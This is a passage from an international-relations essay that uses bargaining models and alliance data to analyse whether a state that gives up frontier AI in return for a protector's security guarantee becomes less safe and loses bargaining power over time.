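Leaders may fear that AI will make retaliation impossible, even if that is far off or never happens. Delaney thinks a disarming strike would be very difficult, but still sees about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Fearon's argument about countermeasures and reply that even unjustified fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

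States that fear losing their nuclear weapons also handle them differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, such as letting software judge whether an attack is under way. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction. An automated system might not have done the same. North Korea stated in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state that expects to lose its weapons has to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

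Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker, which can't be sure that its apparent lead is real. A rival's fear could therefore make the client safer or less safe. The rival might leave the client alone, or it might attack bases on the client's territory at the start of a crisis because it thought the protector was about to strike.

### Pressure that stays below the nuclear threshold

Wealth could also give a state leverage without anyone testing a nuclear threat. A rival might seize an uninhabited island, harass the client's shipping or sabotage its industry, with each step too small to justify a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leading state that gathers overwhelming conventional forces and then demands one concession at a time. That state would be taking a risk, because nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke a nuclear response.

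Winter-Levy replies that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states. That is true, but those states can answer pressure with their own nuclear threats. A client state can only ask its protector to make such a threat, and the protector may well refuse to risk a nuclear war over an island.

The argument that guarantees lose value therefore rests only on the claim about leverage below the nuclear threshold, where the outcome depends on ships, aircraft and drones close enough to intervene. The client will have fewer of these than a faster-growing rival, so it will rely more and more on the protector to supply them. The argument doesn't require AI to make retaliation impossible. If a rival could disarm the protector, the guarantee would collapse, but that would take a large gap between the rival and the protector, and the client's own growth would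 have almost nothing to do with it. Nor does the argument require leaders to fear a disarming strike, although such fear would make any guarantee more dangerous to rely on.

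## Giving up a source of future bargaining power

Two states can settle a dispute without fighting if each gets at least as much as it would expect from a war. The worse a state would do in a war, the less the other side has to offer it. So a client that gives up frontier AI may get worse terms from other states for decades, even if nobody ever attacks it.

### When relative gains matter

In 1988 Joseph Grieco put the realist worry about falling behind into a formula. A state's satisfaction with an agreement is

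U = V − k × (W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds a gap between them. Grieco thought k was larger between enemies than between allies, but never zero. In the earlier example, both economies start at 100 and only the rival has frontier AI. After twenty years the client has gained 64 and the rival 165, so U is 64 − 101k. If nobody had frontier AI, both would gain 49. The client would therefore prefer a world without frontier AI if k were above about 0.15, although that world would make it poorer.

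The formula doesn't explain why a state should care about the gap. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints that states face. States in this account care only about their own gains. When war is too destructive for anyone to start, a state can accept a deal that favours its partner and keep its share. When war is less destructive, and therefore a real possibility, the same state would refuse the deal because its partner could use the larger gain to take some of that share by force.

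How much a rival's growth matters to a client depends largely on the guarantee. As long as the protector makes an attack hopeless, the client can ignore that growth. Once the guarantee is in doubt, the gap that has built up matters a great deal, and by then the client can't easily close it.

Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1991 that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states rises. Suppose each state cares only about its gain compared with the average gain of all the others. If there are two states and a deal gives each of them 10, neither gets ahead. If there are ten states and two of them make the same deal, each of the two gains 10, compared with the other nine states' average gain of about 1.1. This helps a country with no particular enemy, but it helps much less if the main threat is one neighbour, as North Korea is for South Korea. It also works against a client that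 abstains alone, because that client falls behind every state that doesn't abstain.

### Conceding a little at a time

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models how states bargain over something that will affect their next bargain. Two states, A and B, divide a territory. Each year A demands a new division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory permanently. A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held the year before, so if B gives up land now, it will face worse odds next year.

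A does best by demanding just enough to leave B indifferent between fighting and giving in. If B is neutral towards risk, this means

(1 − p(x_old)) / (1 − δ) − c = (1 − x_new) + δ × [(1 − p(x_new)) / (1 − δ) − c]

where x is A's share of the territory, p(x) is A's chance of winning with that share, and c is what war would cost B. The whole territory is worth 1 a year, and δ is how much B values next year's benefits compared with this year's. The left side is what B expects from fighting now. The right side is a year's use of the land B has left, plus the chance to fight next year at the new odds.

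If p(x) has no sudden jumps, A can always find a demand that B would rather accept than fight over. The two states therefore never go to war, even though A can't promise to stop asking for more.

Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of the land, c is 1 and δ is 0.9. A can take c × (1 − δ)², or 1 percent of the territory, every year. If B starts with half, it has no land left after fifty years. If land had no effect on military power, A would take 10 percent of the territory at once and then stop. B resists harder when land is a source of power, which keeps A's yearly demands small, but B eventually loses all its land instead of a fifth of it.

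This outcome depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. The table shows B's share of the territory over time, with the same c and δ.

| Rise in A's chance of winning for each extra 1% of territory | Start | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 50% | 38% | 33% | 31% | 30% |
| 1 point | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 1.5 points | 50% | 42% | 31% | 0% | 0% |

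In the top row, B loses land faster than it loses power. It soon has so much power for its size that A can't get it to give up any more land, and the division stops changing. Fearon calls this defence dominance. B ends up with 30 percent because A makes all the offers and war is costly. The split would be closer to equal if both states were more patient.

In the bottom row, which Fearon calls offence dominance, B loses power faster than it loses land and disappears after thirty years. If A had started with less than 30 percent, A would instead have made concessions until it had almost nothing.

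The bottom row is also where B loses the least in the first ten years. Land matters most to B's survival there, so B is most willing to fight for it and A has to ask for less. A government that judged the three cases by their first decade would rank them in reverse order.

Fearon finds much the same split between balance and elimination under other bargaining procedures, provided that both states can always choose war and all concessions go in one direction. In the defence-dominant case, the result also requires a starting division that isn't too extreme.

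Like this territory, frontier AI both benefits a state directly and gives it power. Fearon suggests that nuclear weapons may have created defence dominance among the major powers. A client without nuclear weapons benefits from this dominance only as long as its protector's deterrent covers it.

An important difference is that B decides every year whether to give up a bit more and can refuse, while a client that promises to abstain for twenty years decides only once. The gap then grows without the client's further consent.

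### Whether frontier AI can be given up in small pieces

Fearon's peaceful result fails if a small concession suddenly changes the odds of winning a war. Suppose a river separates two countries, and either could quickly conquer the other once it had a foothold on the far bank. The last strip of riverbank is a tiny part of a country's territory, but giving it up would leave that country helpless, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance. Fearon's real-world example is the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria.

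In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell found that the size of the jump can matter too. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause war between very patient states, partly because the losses from war become negligible compared with an endless future. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of what the states are fighting over. If the dissatisfied state is not the one making the offers, the jump must then be at least d / (1 − d) to cause war. When war destroys a fifth of the value, that is 25 percentage points. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, a small jump can still cause war.

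An agreement on frontier AI can be divided finely. It could cap training compute at any level, delay access by any number of months, or cover only some uses. Some of these concessions are small. Even with full automation, a client that got every model six months late would end up only about 8 percent behind.

The effects of AI may be harder to divide. If AI systems could do AI research without people, the first country to have them might pull away from one only slightly behind. Software that could find every missile submarine would change the military balance far more than software that could find most of them. A client allowed 90 percent of the leader's computing power might still fall short of such a threshold, and nobody knows in advance where the thresholds are.

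The short lags between leading and following models suggest that change has been gradual so far, but people still did much of the research during that period. Signing the agreement is therefore probably a small concession, with some chance that a very large one follows years later. Fearon's B could refuse when it saw that the riverbank would be next, but the client would have to break a treaty to refuse.

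### When power shifts too fast to bargain

Power can also shift without any concession, because one state grows faster. The rising state might like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, since a war now would be bad for both sides. But once it is strong, nothing forces it to keep the promise. This commitment problem can make the declining state attack while it still has the advantage.

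MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides, has a very simple version with two equally important rounds of bargaining. The declining state attacks if the rising state's chance of winning is about to more than double. A rise from 20 to 50 percent would cause a war, but a rise from 40 to 70 percent would not. In the first case, the declining state can already expect most of the prize, so even an offer of everything in the first round wouldn't improve its position much.

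Powell's condition is more general. Bargaining fails if power shifts by more in one period than the two states would save by avoiding war. For very patient states, this simplifies to

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of winning and d is again the fraction that war destroys.

Suppose war destroys 20 percent of what two states are dividing, and the rising state's chance of winning will go from 30 to 60 percent next year. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of getting the remaining 80 percent, which is worth 56 percent of the total. If it waits, the rising state can insist on 60 percent of 80 percent, or 48 percent, leaving the declining state 52 percent. Generous terms this year can't make up for getting less in every later year, so a patient state fights. If the rising state's chance were going to reach only 50 percent, waiting would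 leave the declining state 60 percent, and it would keep the peace. In this example, a patient declining state fights if it expects the rising state's chance to increase by more than 25 points.

A growth gap usually changes the odds much more slowly than that. In the earlier example, the rival grows at 10 percent a year and the client at 2 percent. If the rival's chance of winning equals its share of their combined forces, that chance rises from 50 to 73 percent over twenty years, but by no more than 1.6 points in any single year.

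*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) shows that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Suppose a war between the client and rival above would destroy only 5 percent of the total, and leaders discount the future by 1 percent a year. By fighting today, the client can expect 47.5 percent of the total. In twenty years, the rival will be able to insist on about 70 percent. Even if the rival gave the client everything until then, this would be worth only 43 percent to the client today, less than it can expect from fighting.

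That result holds only if war destroys little and leaders are extraordinarily patient. If war destroyed 20 percent, or if leaders discounted the future by 3 percent a year, the client would do better to wait. A war with a nuclear-armed rival would destroy far more than 20 percent, so a preventive attack by the client is very unlikely.

But those who expect their position to worsen can act early without going to war. Powell applies the same reasoning to coups and to governments that limit what their successors can do. A client that foresaw its decline could leave the agreement, or demand better terms, while it still had engineers and companies that could build AI. An agreement to forgo frontier AI might therefore be most at risk in its early years, when the gap is still hard to see.

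### Growth, arming and intentions

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. In its model, peace lasts if other states can see the investment, because the threat of preventive war deters states from arming. If a state can arm in secret, it may try to finish an arsenal before others find out. Knowing this, the others may attack without conclusive proof that it is arming. The paper's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

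This fits the growth gap rather well. Growth gives the rival the means to arm quickly, and the sudden shift comes when it does so. If the rival above spent 10 percent of its output on defence in year 20, and its factories could deliver, its chance of winning would rise by about ten percentage points in one year. The client should also worry about secrecy. Other states can see a large data centre being built, but may not know what its software can do. A client that has promised to abstain could also be suspected of training models secretly, and would have trouble proving that it wasn't.

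The rising state's intentions also matter. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. The declining state can respond with limited containment, which gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly. Cooperation by the rising state is then better evidence of good intentions, and the declining state can avoid a preventive war even if the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible.

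A client can therefore reasonably treat its protector's growth differently from its rival's. The client has decades of evidence about a protector like the United States. Limited containment of a rival is harder for a client without frontier AI, because it would need its protector to do most of the containing.

### When a strong state holds a weaker one back

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes a danger from a state that is already strong, whereas in the models so far the danger comes from a state that is getting stronger. The strong state controls markets or resources that a weaker state needs, and can't commit to not using that control to take some of the weaker state's gains or slow its growth. The weaker state then invests less, because it will keep only part of the return. This lost investment makes peace wasteful, and the weaker state may choose to fight a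 war it will probably lose rather than stagnate permanently.

With two periods and fixed military strength, their condition for peace is

δ × L ≤ (1 + δ) × C

where L is what the weaker state's economy loses through underinvestment in the second period and C is what war would cost the two states together in each period. In other words, peace lasts if it wastes less than war would.

Suppose output rises with the square root of investment. If the weaker state would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, it has enough bargaining power that underinvestment wastes only 16 percent of what its economy could yield after the cost of investment. If its chance is 30 percent, the waste is 49 percent. If war would cost the two states 20 percent of that potential yield in each of two periods, and they value both periods equally, peace lasts in the first case and fails in the second. The weaker state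 therefore has more reason to fight when its chance of winning is lower, and this can be true even if its power is rising.

Monteiro and Debs find that, over a longer period, efficient peace also requires that the strong state can't greatly affect the weaker state's military prospects by interfering with its economy. This condition is hard to meet if the resource is frontier AI, which could affect both growth and weapons.

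The main example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Japan's economy was 23 percent as large as the American one in 1940, up from 15 percent in 1929. Japan imported much of its oil from the United States, which cut off sales in the summer of 1941 as Japanese forces advanced into Southeast Asia. Japanese leaders chose to attack a far richer country rather than accept the decline that the embargo threatened.

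The theory helps explain why a weak but rising state might do that, but the case isn't a clean test because the United States was responding to Japan's conquests as well as its growth. Monteiro and Debs's second example, Germany's declaration of war on the United States a few days later, is less convincing. American loans to Germany had dried up around 1929 mainly because of a financial crisis, and Hitler wanted to conquer eastern Europe anyway. Monteiro and Debs present economic motives as one of several causes of the war.

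A client is very unlikely to attack its protector over access to AI, but it might well underinvest. Companies will hesitate to build a factory around models that a foreign government can switch off, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models for eighteen days in June 2026. The client could therefore lose growth even if its protector never intended to cut it off.

Agreements that keep frontier AI from the rival would improve the future military balance for the client, but the theory implies that they would also give the rival a reason to fight, possibly on the client's territory. In 2018 Monteiro and Debs thought economic relations between the United States and China favoured peace, partly because China's membership of the World Trade Organization made it costly for Washington to restrict Chinese trade. They wrote this before American controls on AI chips began in 2022.

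### Bargaining over power itself

If a coming shift in power is dangerous, states could negotiate about the shift itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) adds this possibility to a two-period model like Powell's by letting states trade weapons and other sources of power as well as territory. A rising state can make its promises credible by giving up enough of its future strength that it won't profit from breaking them. In the basic version of the model, war never happens, however large the expected shift.

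States have often made such deals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, which was on course to overtake Britain at sea, agreed to limit its fleet and scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the Second World War, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which let West Germany get rich again but made it hard for it to rearm without France noticing.

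An agreement to forgo frontier AI is also a bargain over a source of power, but the wrong state makes the concession. In Chadefaux's solution, the rising state gives something up to reassure the declining one, whereas here the client becomes the declining state by giving up AI. This may reassure others, but it makes the commitment problem worse for the client. A deal that followed Chadefaux's logic would limit what the protector and especially the rival could do with their growing power.

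Chadefaux also explains why that kind of deal may be hard to get. Warships are useful mainly for fighting, so a state can give them up and stay rich. AI brings both wealth and military power, and a state may refuse to give up growth just to calm its neighbours; Chadefaux's example is China. In the model, war becomes possible again when the same resource provides both benefits and power and the two states value the future differently. The worst combination is a patient declining state and an impatient rising one, which won't make large concessions now for later gains.

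Other states also make it harder to give up a source of future bargaining power. If China limited its AI to reassure Japan, it would also weaken itself relative to the United States and India. In Chadefaux's three-state model, this side effect can make a concession so harmful to the state making it that war is preferable.

Some sources of power, such as knowledge and military training, cannot be handed over, and others, such as a first nuclear weapon, add power all at once. Domestic politics can also be an obstacle. In 1930 an assassin shot and fatally wounded the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after his government signed a naval agreement that nationalists considered a betrayal. A leader who gave up frontier AI might face similar anger, especially if the economy then fell behind.

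These obstacles are serious, but most apply to limiting growth as a whole. Coal and steel were also important for both wealth and war, and the European arrangement worked by making their use visible rather than by keeping West Germany poor. Governments might be able to make particular military uses of AI visible in a similar way, although software is much easier to hide than steel.

### Whether the client could start again

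William Spaniel makes a more hopeful argument about nuclear weapons in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019). He argues that a state's agreement to forgo nuclear weapons in return for concessions can last because the state could still build the weapons later. If the concessions stop, the state can restart its programme, so the other side keeps making them to prevent that.

A simplified version shows what the option is worth. Suppose a weapon would cost k to build and, after T years, would bring its owner an extra benefit of g every year. To make building it unattractive, the other side has to offer at least

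y = δ^T × g − (1 − δ) × k

a year. If g is 10, k is 40, δ is 0.9 and the weapon takes one year to build, y is 5. If the cost doubles to 80, y falls to 1. If the cost stays at 40 but building takes five years, y falls to 1.9. A state that could restart only slowly or at great expense gets much less for its restraint.

The option to build nuclear weapons has lasted. Since giving up its weapons programme, South Korea has built a large nuclear power industry and trained thousands of engineers. A bomb made to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a country that waits fifty years can build a useful weapon without first catching up on fifty years of progress.

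If a client stopped developing frontier AI in 2026 and started again in 2036, its old models would be almost worthless and reaching the frontier would cost far more. But if it only needed what the leaders had a year or two earlier, restarting might be quite cheap. Having the technology could also become more valuable, which would increase g and give the client more to bargain with.

The answer also depends on what the client has given up. If it stopped training models but kept using them, it would still have data centres, customers and engineers who understood the technology. It could begin by adapting an open model instead of training one from scratch. The option would probably remain open for many years, though the client might never reach the frontier alone.

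If the client had also stopped using frontier AI, most of this would be gone. Its best researchers would have moved abroad, and its companies would have no experience with the tools. The client could buy some of that back, but it would have less money relative to other states every year. A client limited to approved uses would be in between, with plenty of people who could operate the models but few who could build them.

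Even a well-prepared client needs chips to restart, so its protector can block the restart if it and its allies control the supply. They would probably notice the attempt, because a frontier data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity. Countries that supply nuclear fuel and equipment have some of the same control over a weapons programme, but the amount of material needed for a small arsenal is far smaller than the number of chips needed for a frontier data centre, and North Korea built its arsenal under heavy sanctions.

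The threat to restart training also has to worry other countries. A country's first nuclear weapon changes every neighbour's calculations, even if the design is old. But if a client resumed training and produced a model three years behind the best, hardly anyone would be alarmed, so its protector would have little reason to keep rewarding its restraint. The client would keep some bargaining power if the agreement was meant to stop dangerous AI from being built anywhere and a model three years behind was still capable enough to be dangerous, because even a late and clumsy restart would then threaten the whole agreement.

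## What a growing gap does to a guarantee

A client that can't easily return to frontier AI depends heavily on its protector, which must be both able and willing to defend it. Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign-policy think tank, says a threat deters only if the adversary believes that whoever makes it is able and willing to carry it out. The client also has to consider what it would do if the protector couldn't or wouldn't help.

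### Ability, will and fallback

Let a be the client's chance of surviving a war as an independent state if the protector fights for it, and f its chance if it fights alone. If w is the chance that the protector does fight, the client's overall chance is

S = w × a + (1 − w) × f

and the guarantee adds w × (a − f) to what the client could manage by itself.

Suppose two clients each have a protector that is 80 percent likely to fight for them, and a 90 percent chance of surviving if it does. They differ only in their fallback.

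| | Fallback of 50% | Fallback of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Client's overall chance of surviving | 82% | 74% |
| What the guarantee adds | 32 points | 64 points |
| What the client loses if w falls to 60% | 8 points | 16 points |

The client with the worse fallback gets twice as much from its guarantee but is still less safe. Saying that a guarantee "loses value" can therefore mean either that it adds less safety or that the client is less safe with it. A weakening client may need its guarantee more each year even as it becomes less safe. For a state deciding whether to give up frontier AI, safety is the better measure, because needing more protection does not make a state better off.

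The protector can also demand more from a client that needs it more. In *The cost of security*, Johnson (2015) models the policy concessions that a threatened state makes to win a defender. If the two states in the example split the benefit of the guarantee evenly, the client with a 50 percent fallback makes concessions worth 16 points, and the client with a 10 percent fallback makes concessions worth 32. These concessions might be a base, better trade terms or a wider ban on AI. A client whose fallback drops from 50 to 10 percent therefore loses 8 points of safety and makes concessions worth 16 points more.

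A dependent client may also have to follow its protector's advice about the rival. In the model from *To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds 2014), allies can influence how a threatened state bargains, and a state that values its alliance highly has reason to listen when its ally recommends a settlement. Settling often keeps the peace, but the client may have to give up an island or a fishing ground.

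An alliance can leave a state worse off than having no ally. In *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, Narang and LeVeck (2019) point to this danger when the ally is unreliable, because a state that trusts an ally may cut its own military spending. Suppose a client would have kept a 50 percent fallback without the guarantee, but lets it fall to 10 percent because it feels protected. The guarantee then makes the client better off only if the protector is more than 50 percent likely to fight. A client that forgoes frontier AI could lose its fallback without cutting its defence budget, because its economy grows more slowly than the rival's.

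### Four ways the gap could open

The client's safety depends on which states grow fast. Suppose the client and the rival start with equal forces, and the protector can send twice as many as either of them. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces. Fast economies grow at 10 percent a year and slow ones at 2 percent, so after twenty years, once forces have caught up with output, a state that grew fast has 4.5 times the forces it would have had if it had grown slowly. The protector remains 80 percent likely to fight.

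| | Client alone | Client with protector | Client's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the states sign | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| Only the rival grows fast | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Only the protector grows fast | 50% | 91% | 83% |
| Both grow fast, the client doesn't | 18% | 69% | 59% |
| All three hold back | 50% | 75% | 70% |

The numbers are invented and describe a war without nuclear weapons. If the rival believed the protector's nuclear threat, that threat could prevent an attack in every row.

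The claim that a guarantee loses value clearly holds if only the rival grows fast. Even with a protector certain to fight, the client's chance of winning would be only 40 percent, down from the 50 percent it once had alone. The protector would probably also be less likely to fight, since governments are reluctant to join wars they expect to lose. If the chance that it fights, w, fell to 50 percent, the client's overall chance of winning would be 29 percent. If the client had refused the bargain and kept frontier AI, it would have grown as fast as the rival and still had a 50 percent chance alone.

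For an American ally that fears China, such a future is possible but not the most likely. American developers lead Chinese ones by some months, so something would have to hold back the United States and not China, perhaps an agreement that Washington kept and Beijing broke. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that a state that slows its development alone risks falling behind its rivals. A milder version of this future has already happened without AI, since China's economy has grown faster than America's for decades and the United States has had to maintain its guarantees in East Asia despite that.

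If only the protector grows fast, the client becomes safer without doing anything. Its fallback against the rival stays at 50 percent, while the protector becomes overwhelmingly strong. The protector's will could fall from 80 to 49 percent before the client was worse off than when it signed. The rival may also come to depend on trade with the protector's large economy, and fear of losing that trade would give it another reason not to attack.

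But the client has no fallback against the protector itself. Britain and Portugal have been allies since the fourteenth century, and in the nineteenth Britain industrialised while Portugal largely didn't. Britain was still well able to defend Portugal, but in 1890 it used threats to make Portugal withdraw from territory between Angola and Mozambique. In 1898 it secretly agreed with Germany on how to divide Portuguese colonies if Portugal could not pay its debts, and a year later it reaffirmed its promise to defend the colonies. Portugal kept its independence, as well as Angola and Mozambique. Leicht expects countries without frontier AI to be similarly "subject to the whims and wishes of the powerful".

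When the protector and the rival both grow fast and the client doesn't, the result is doubtful. The protector's forces keep pace with the rival's, so the client's chance with help falls only from 75 to 69 percent, entirely because its own forces now add little. Its chance without help drops to 18 percent. If the protector is 80 percent likely to fight, the client's overall chance falls to 59 percent. Even if the protector were certain to fight, the overall chance would be 69 percent, still below the original 70.

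This matters less if the client was weak to begin with. If its forces had been a tenth of the rival's from the start, its overall chance would have fallen only from 56 to 54 percent. Estonia could never have held off Russia alone, so it has little fallback to lose, while Poland, Japan and South Korea have much more.

The client also has to compare the bargain with what it could have had by refusing. With frontier AI and no protector, it would have kept up with the rival and had a 50 percent chance. The bargain starts out 20 points better than that and ends up 9 points better. If the protector's will fell below about 63 percent, the client would have been safer on its own. (A client that could have kept both the AI and the guarantee would have been safer still, but the protector might not have offered that.)

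The table may overstate the client's security in this case, because it assumes the protector's forces arrive in time. Most of those forces are usually based elsewhere. If the client can hold out for a month, they can help defend it, but if the rival overruns it in three days, they have to retake it, which is much harder. The client's own forces therefore affect what its protector can do, and the first days would matter more against a rival that used AI to move faster.

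If all three states hold back, nothing in the table changes, and the guarantee keeps its value. But it is hard to make sure they all do. Barnett argues that sustained restraint requires international verification, which could fail in several ways. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Once it exists, its owner can't easily prove that every copy has been deleted. Better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a state that cheated after five years would need less than half a percent of the computing power it would need today, unless the agreement also slowed research.

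Successful cheating would turn mutual restraint into the case in which only the rival grows fast. If the chance of that were one in ten and the client ended up with the 36 percent in the table, its expected loss would be about 3 points, less than it would lose by abstaining alone while both of the others grow fast. Even under mutual restraint, the guarantee can weaken if the rival's economy grows faster for ordinary reasons.

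A guarantee is meant to prevent war, so the client's chance of surviving one matters mostly for its effect on the rival's decision to attack. Suppose the rival's losses from a war would equal 40 percent of what it would gain by winning. It then attacks only if its chance of winning is above 40 percent. That chance is 30 percent when the states sign the guarantee, and it could rise to 39 percent without any attack. In the case where both the protector and the rival grow fast, it reaches 41 percent. Protection could therefore weaken for many years with no visible effect and then fail within a few more.

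### Whether a richer protector would still care

The table's least realistic assumption is that the protector's will stays at 80 percent. A protector that grows 4.5 times as large relative to its client may well come to see the client differently.

A protector whose economy far outgrew its client's would need the client's trade less. A client that accounts for 5 percent of the protector's trade today might account for about 1 percent after twenty years. Leicht thinks Japanese machines or Milanese suits might buy "an ever-shrinking slice" of the world economy, and that a country with a second-best AI industry would have very little to offer the leaders. Signorino and Tarar (2006), who tested a mathematical model of deterrence against historical cases, found that trade, arms transfers and alliances affect the decisions of attackers and defenders. Many of the factors they tested have nonlinear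 effects, so a large fall in trade might not greatly reduce the protector's willingness to defend the client.

Some clients make things that AI requires. South Korean companies produce most of the advanced memory in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes chip-printing machines. As AI grows, these suppliers become more important, at least until the protector can replace them. A client that mainly exported cars or financial services would not have this safeguard.

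The future value of a client's bases is harder to judge. Drones and missiles with longer ranges could let the protector fight from further away. But some radar stations and submarine sensors have to be near the rival's coast, and a client's location doesn't become obsolete. A client whose economy stagnated would probably keep its protector's attention if it were next to an important strait.

If machines do most of the fighting, the client's army adds less to the alliance, and the protector has less reason to keep its own soldiers on the client's territory. Withdrawing them could weaken the guarantee more than the loss of their firepower would suggest. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) argues that lasting deployments on an ally's territory signal that a commitment is credible, while forces kept nearby can intervene but leave more doubt about whether they will. Troops are convincing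 partly because an attacker would have to kill them, and their government could then hardly stay out. The destruction of a few hundred drones would put far less pressure on a president to intervene.

A richer protector also has good reasons to care at least as much as before. One is that protection may become cheap. Suppose defending the client takes forces that cost the protector 0.5 percent of its output. If only the protector grows fast, the same forces cost it about 0.1 percent after twenty years. If the rival grows just as fast, the protector has to expand its forces to match and the share stays at 0.5 percent, so this argument fails in the case where the client most needs protection. A deployment also shows commitment partly because it is expensive, so a rival might not be impressed by one the protector could easily afford.

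Reputation is a better reason. Leaders have often believed that breaking one promise would make all their others less credible, and Lyndon Johnson defended the war in Vietnam on these grounds. But allies don't always agree. During the 1954–55 crisis over small islands that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, several American allies worried more that Washington would drag them into a war than that it would abandon Taiwan.

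A bargain over frontier AI gives the protector a more specific reputation to lose. If it had persuaded ten states to give up frontier AI in return for protection and then abandoned one, the other nine would have an obvious reason to start building it again. This concern depends on whether the protector still fears that they would, not on the size of the abandoned client's economy.

The rival may lose interest in the client as well. If the client's economy matters less and less to the protector, it also matters less and less to a rival that is growing just as fast. A rival that wanted the client for its factories might find it cheaper to build new ones. This gives Taiwan little reassurance, because China's claim to it is about national unity rather than factories.

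On balance, a growing gap probably reduces the certainty of the protector's will more than its strength. Trade and shared military effort give many people in the protector's country a practical interest in the client that survives elections. Reputation and an interest in restraint depend more on what particular leaders believe.

### Whether shifts in power break alliances

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that states honoured about 75 percent of their alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted a broken commitment. Major powers and non-democracies also broke theirs more often, which Leeds attributes to the milder consequences they face. In a more recent count covering two centuries, states fulfilled about two thirds of their alliances. Reliability has been lower since 1945, although a few closely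 related cases account for much of that decline.

Most alliances never face that test, so why they end also matters. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, a manuscript later published as *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun (2006) followed 304 alliances signed by pairs of states between 1816 and 1989. By 2001, a member had broken the terms or withdrawn early in 105 of them. In another 75, the members had agreed to replace their main obligations with new ones. Only 47 had ended on schedule. The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average.

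Leeds and Savun measured each state's power as its share of the world total on a six-component index. They counted a change in power if either member's share had risen or fallen by more than 10 percent since signing. Among alliances that had lasted equally long, those with a change in power had an 88 percent higher risk of ending early. If the risk were normally 5 percent a year, it would be 9.4 percent after such a change, and an alliance's chance of lasting twenty years would fall from 36 to 14 percent.

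According to the coefficients that Leeds and Savun report, the risk that a member would violate or abandon the alliance was about 2.5 times as high after a change in power. The partners mostly didn't respond by adjusting the terms, and the effect on renegotiation was small enough to be due to chance. Alliances with a fixed term were 168 percent more likely to be renegotiated, whether or not power had changed.

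A client's guarantee looks like the kind of alliance that is least likely to be violated. The risk of violation was 59 percent lower in alliances between a major and a minor power than in alliances between states of the same rank. It was 62 percent lower in treaties that also covered non-military cooperation. If these effects multiply, as the model assumes, an unequal alliance that had gone through a change in power was about as likely to be violated as an equal one that hadn't. Leeds and Savun cite an explanation by the political scientist James Morrow, who argued that minor powers give the major power something else it wants in exchange for security. Giving up frontier AI would be a concession of this kind.

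Rivals also seem to notice when power shifts. *Power changes, alliance credibility, and extended deterrence* (Johnson and Joiner, 2021) found that between 1816 and 2000, members of defensive alliances were more often the target of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war, when their allies had gone through a significant change in power. *Capability, Credibility, and Extended General Deterrence* (Johnson, Leeds and Wu, 2015) found that defence pacts with more military capability and credibility made other states less likely to start such disputes with a member. This supports treating ability and will as separate parts of a guarantee's value.

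These effects are modest. By one estimate, the most deterrent type of alliance lowers the predicted chance of a dispute by only 18 percent, although the reduction is larger when a major power protects a minor one. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because states tend to look for allies when they expect trouble.

Johnson and colleagues found that members of pacts with more peacetime military coordination, such as joint bases and planning, were less likely to be attacked. But Leeds and Savun found that alliances with such coordination were about twice as likely to end in violation. They suspect that some of these treaties collapsed early because the members quarreled over the coordination itself, as a 1980 alliance between Syria and Libya did when the two couldn't agree on how to merge. If so, the finding is weak evidence about an arrangement as settled as the American one with South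 Korea.

*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* (Johnson and Wolford, 2023) combines a bargaining model with data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2000. When an ally has become much stronger or weaker, rivals start more disputes, but these disputes are less likely to escalate, because the threatened state also doubts its ally and makes concessions. A client could therefore lose much of the value of its guarantee without a war, and the loss may be easy to miss if each concession is small and looks reasonable at the time.

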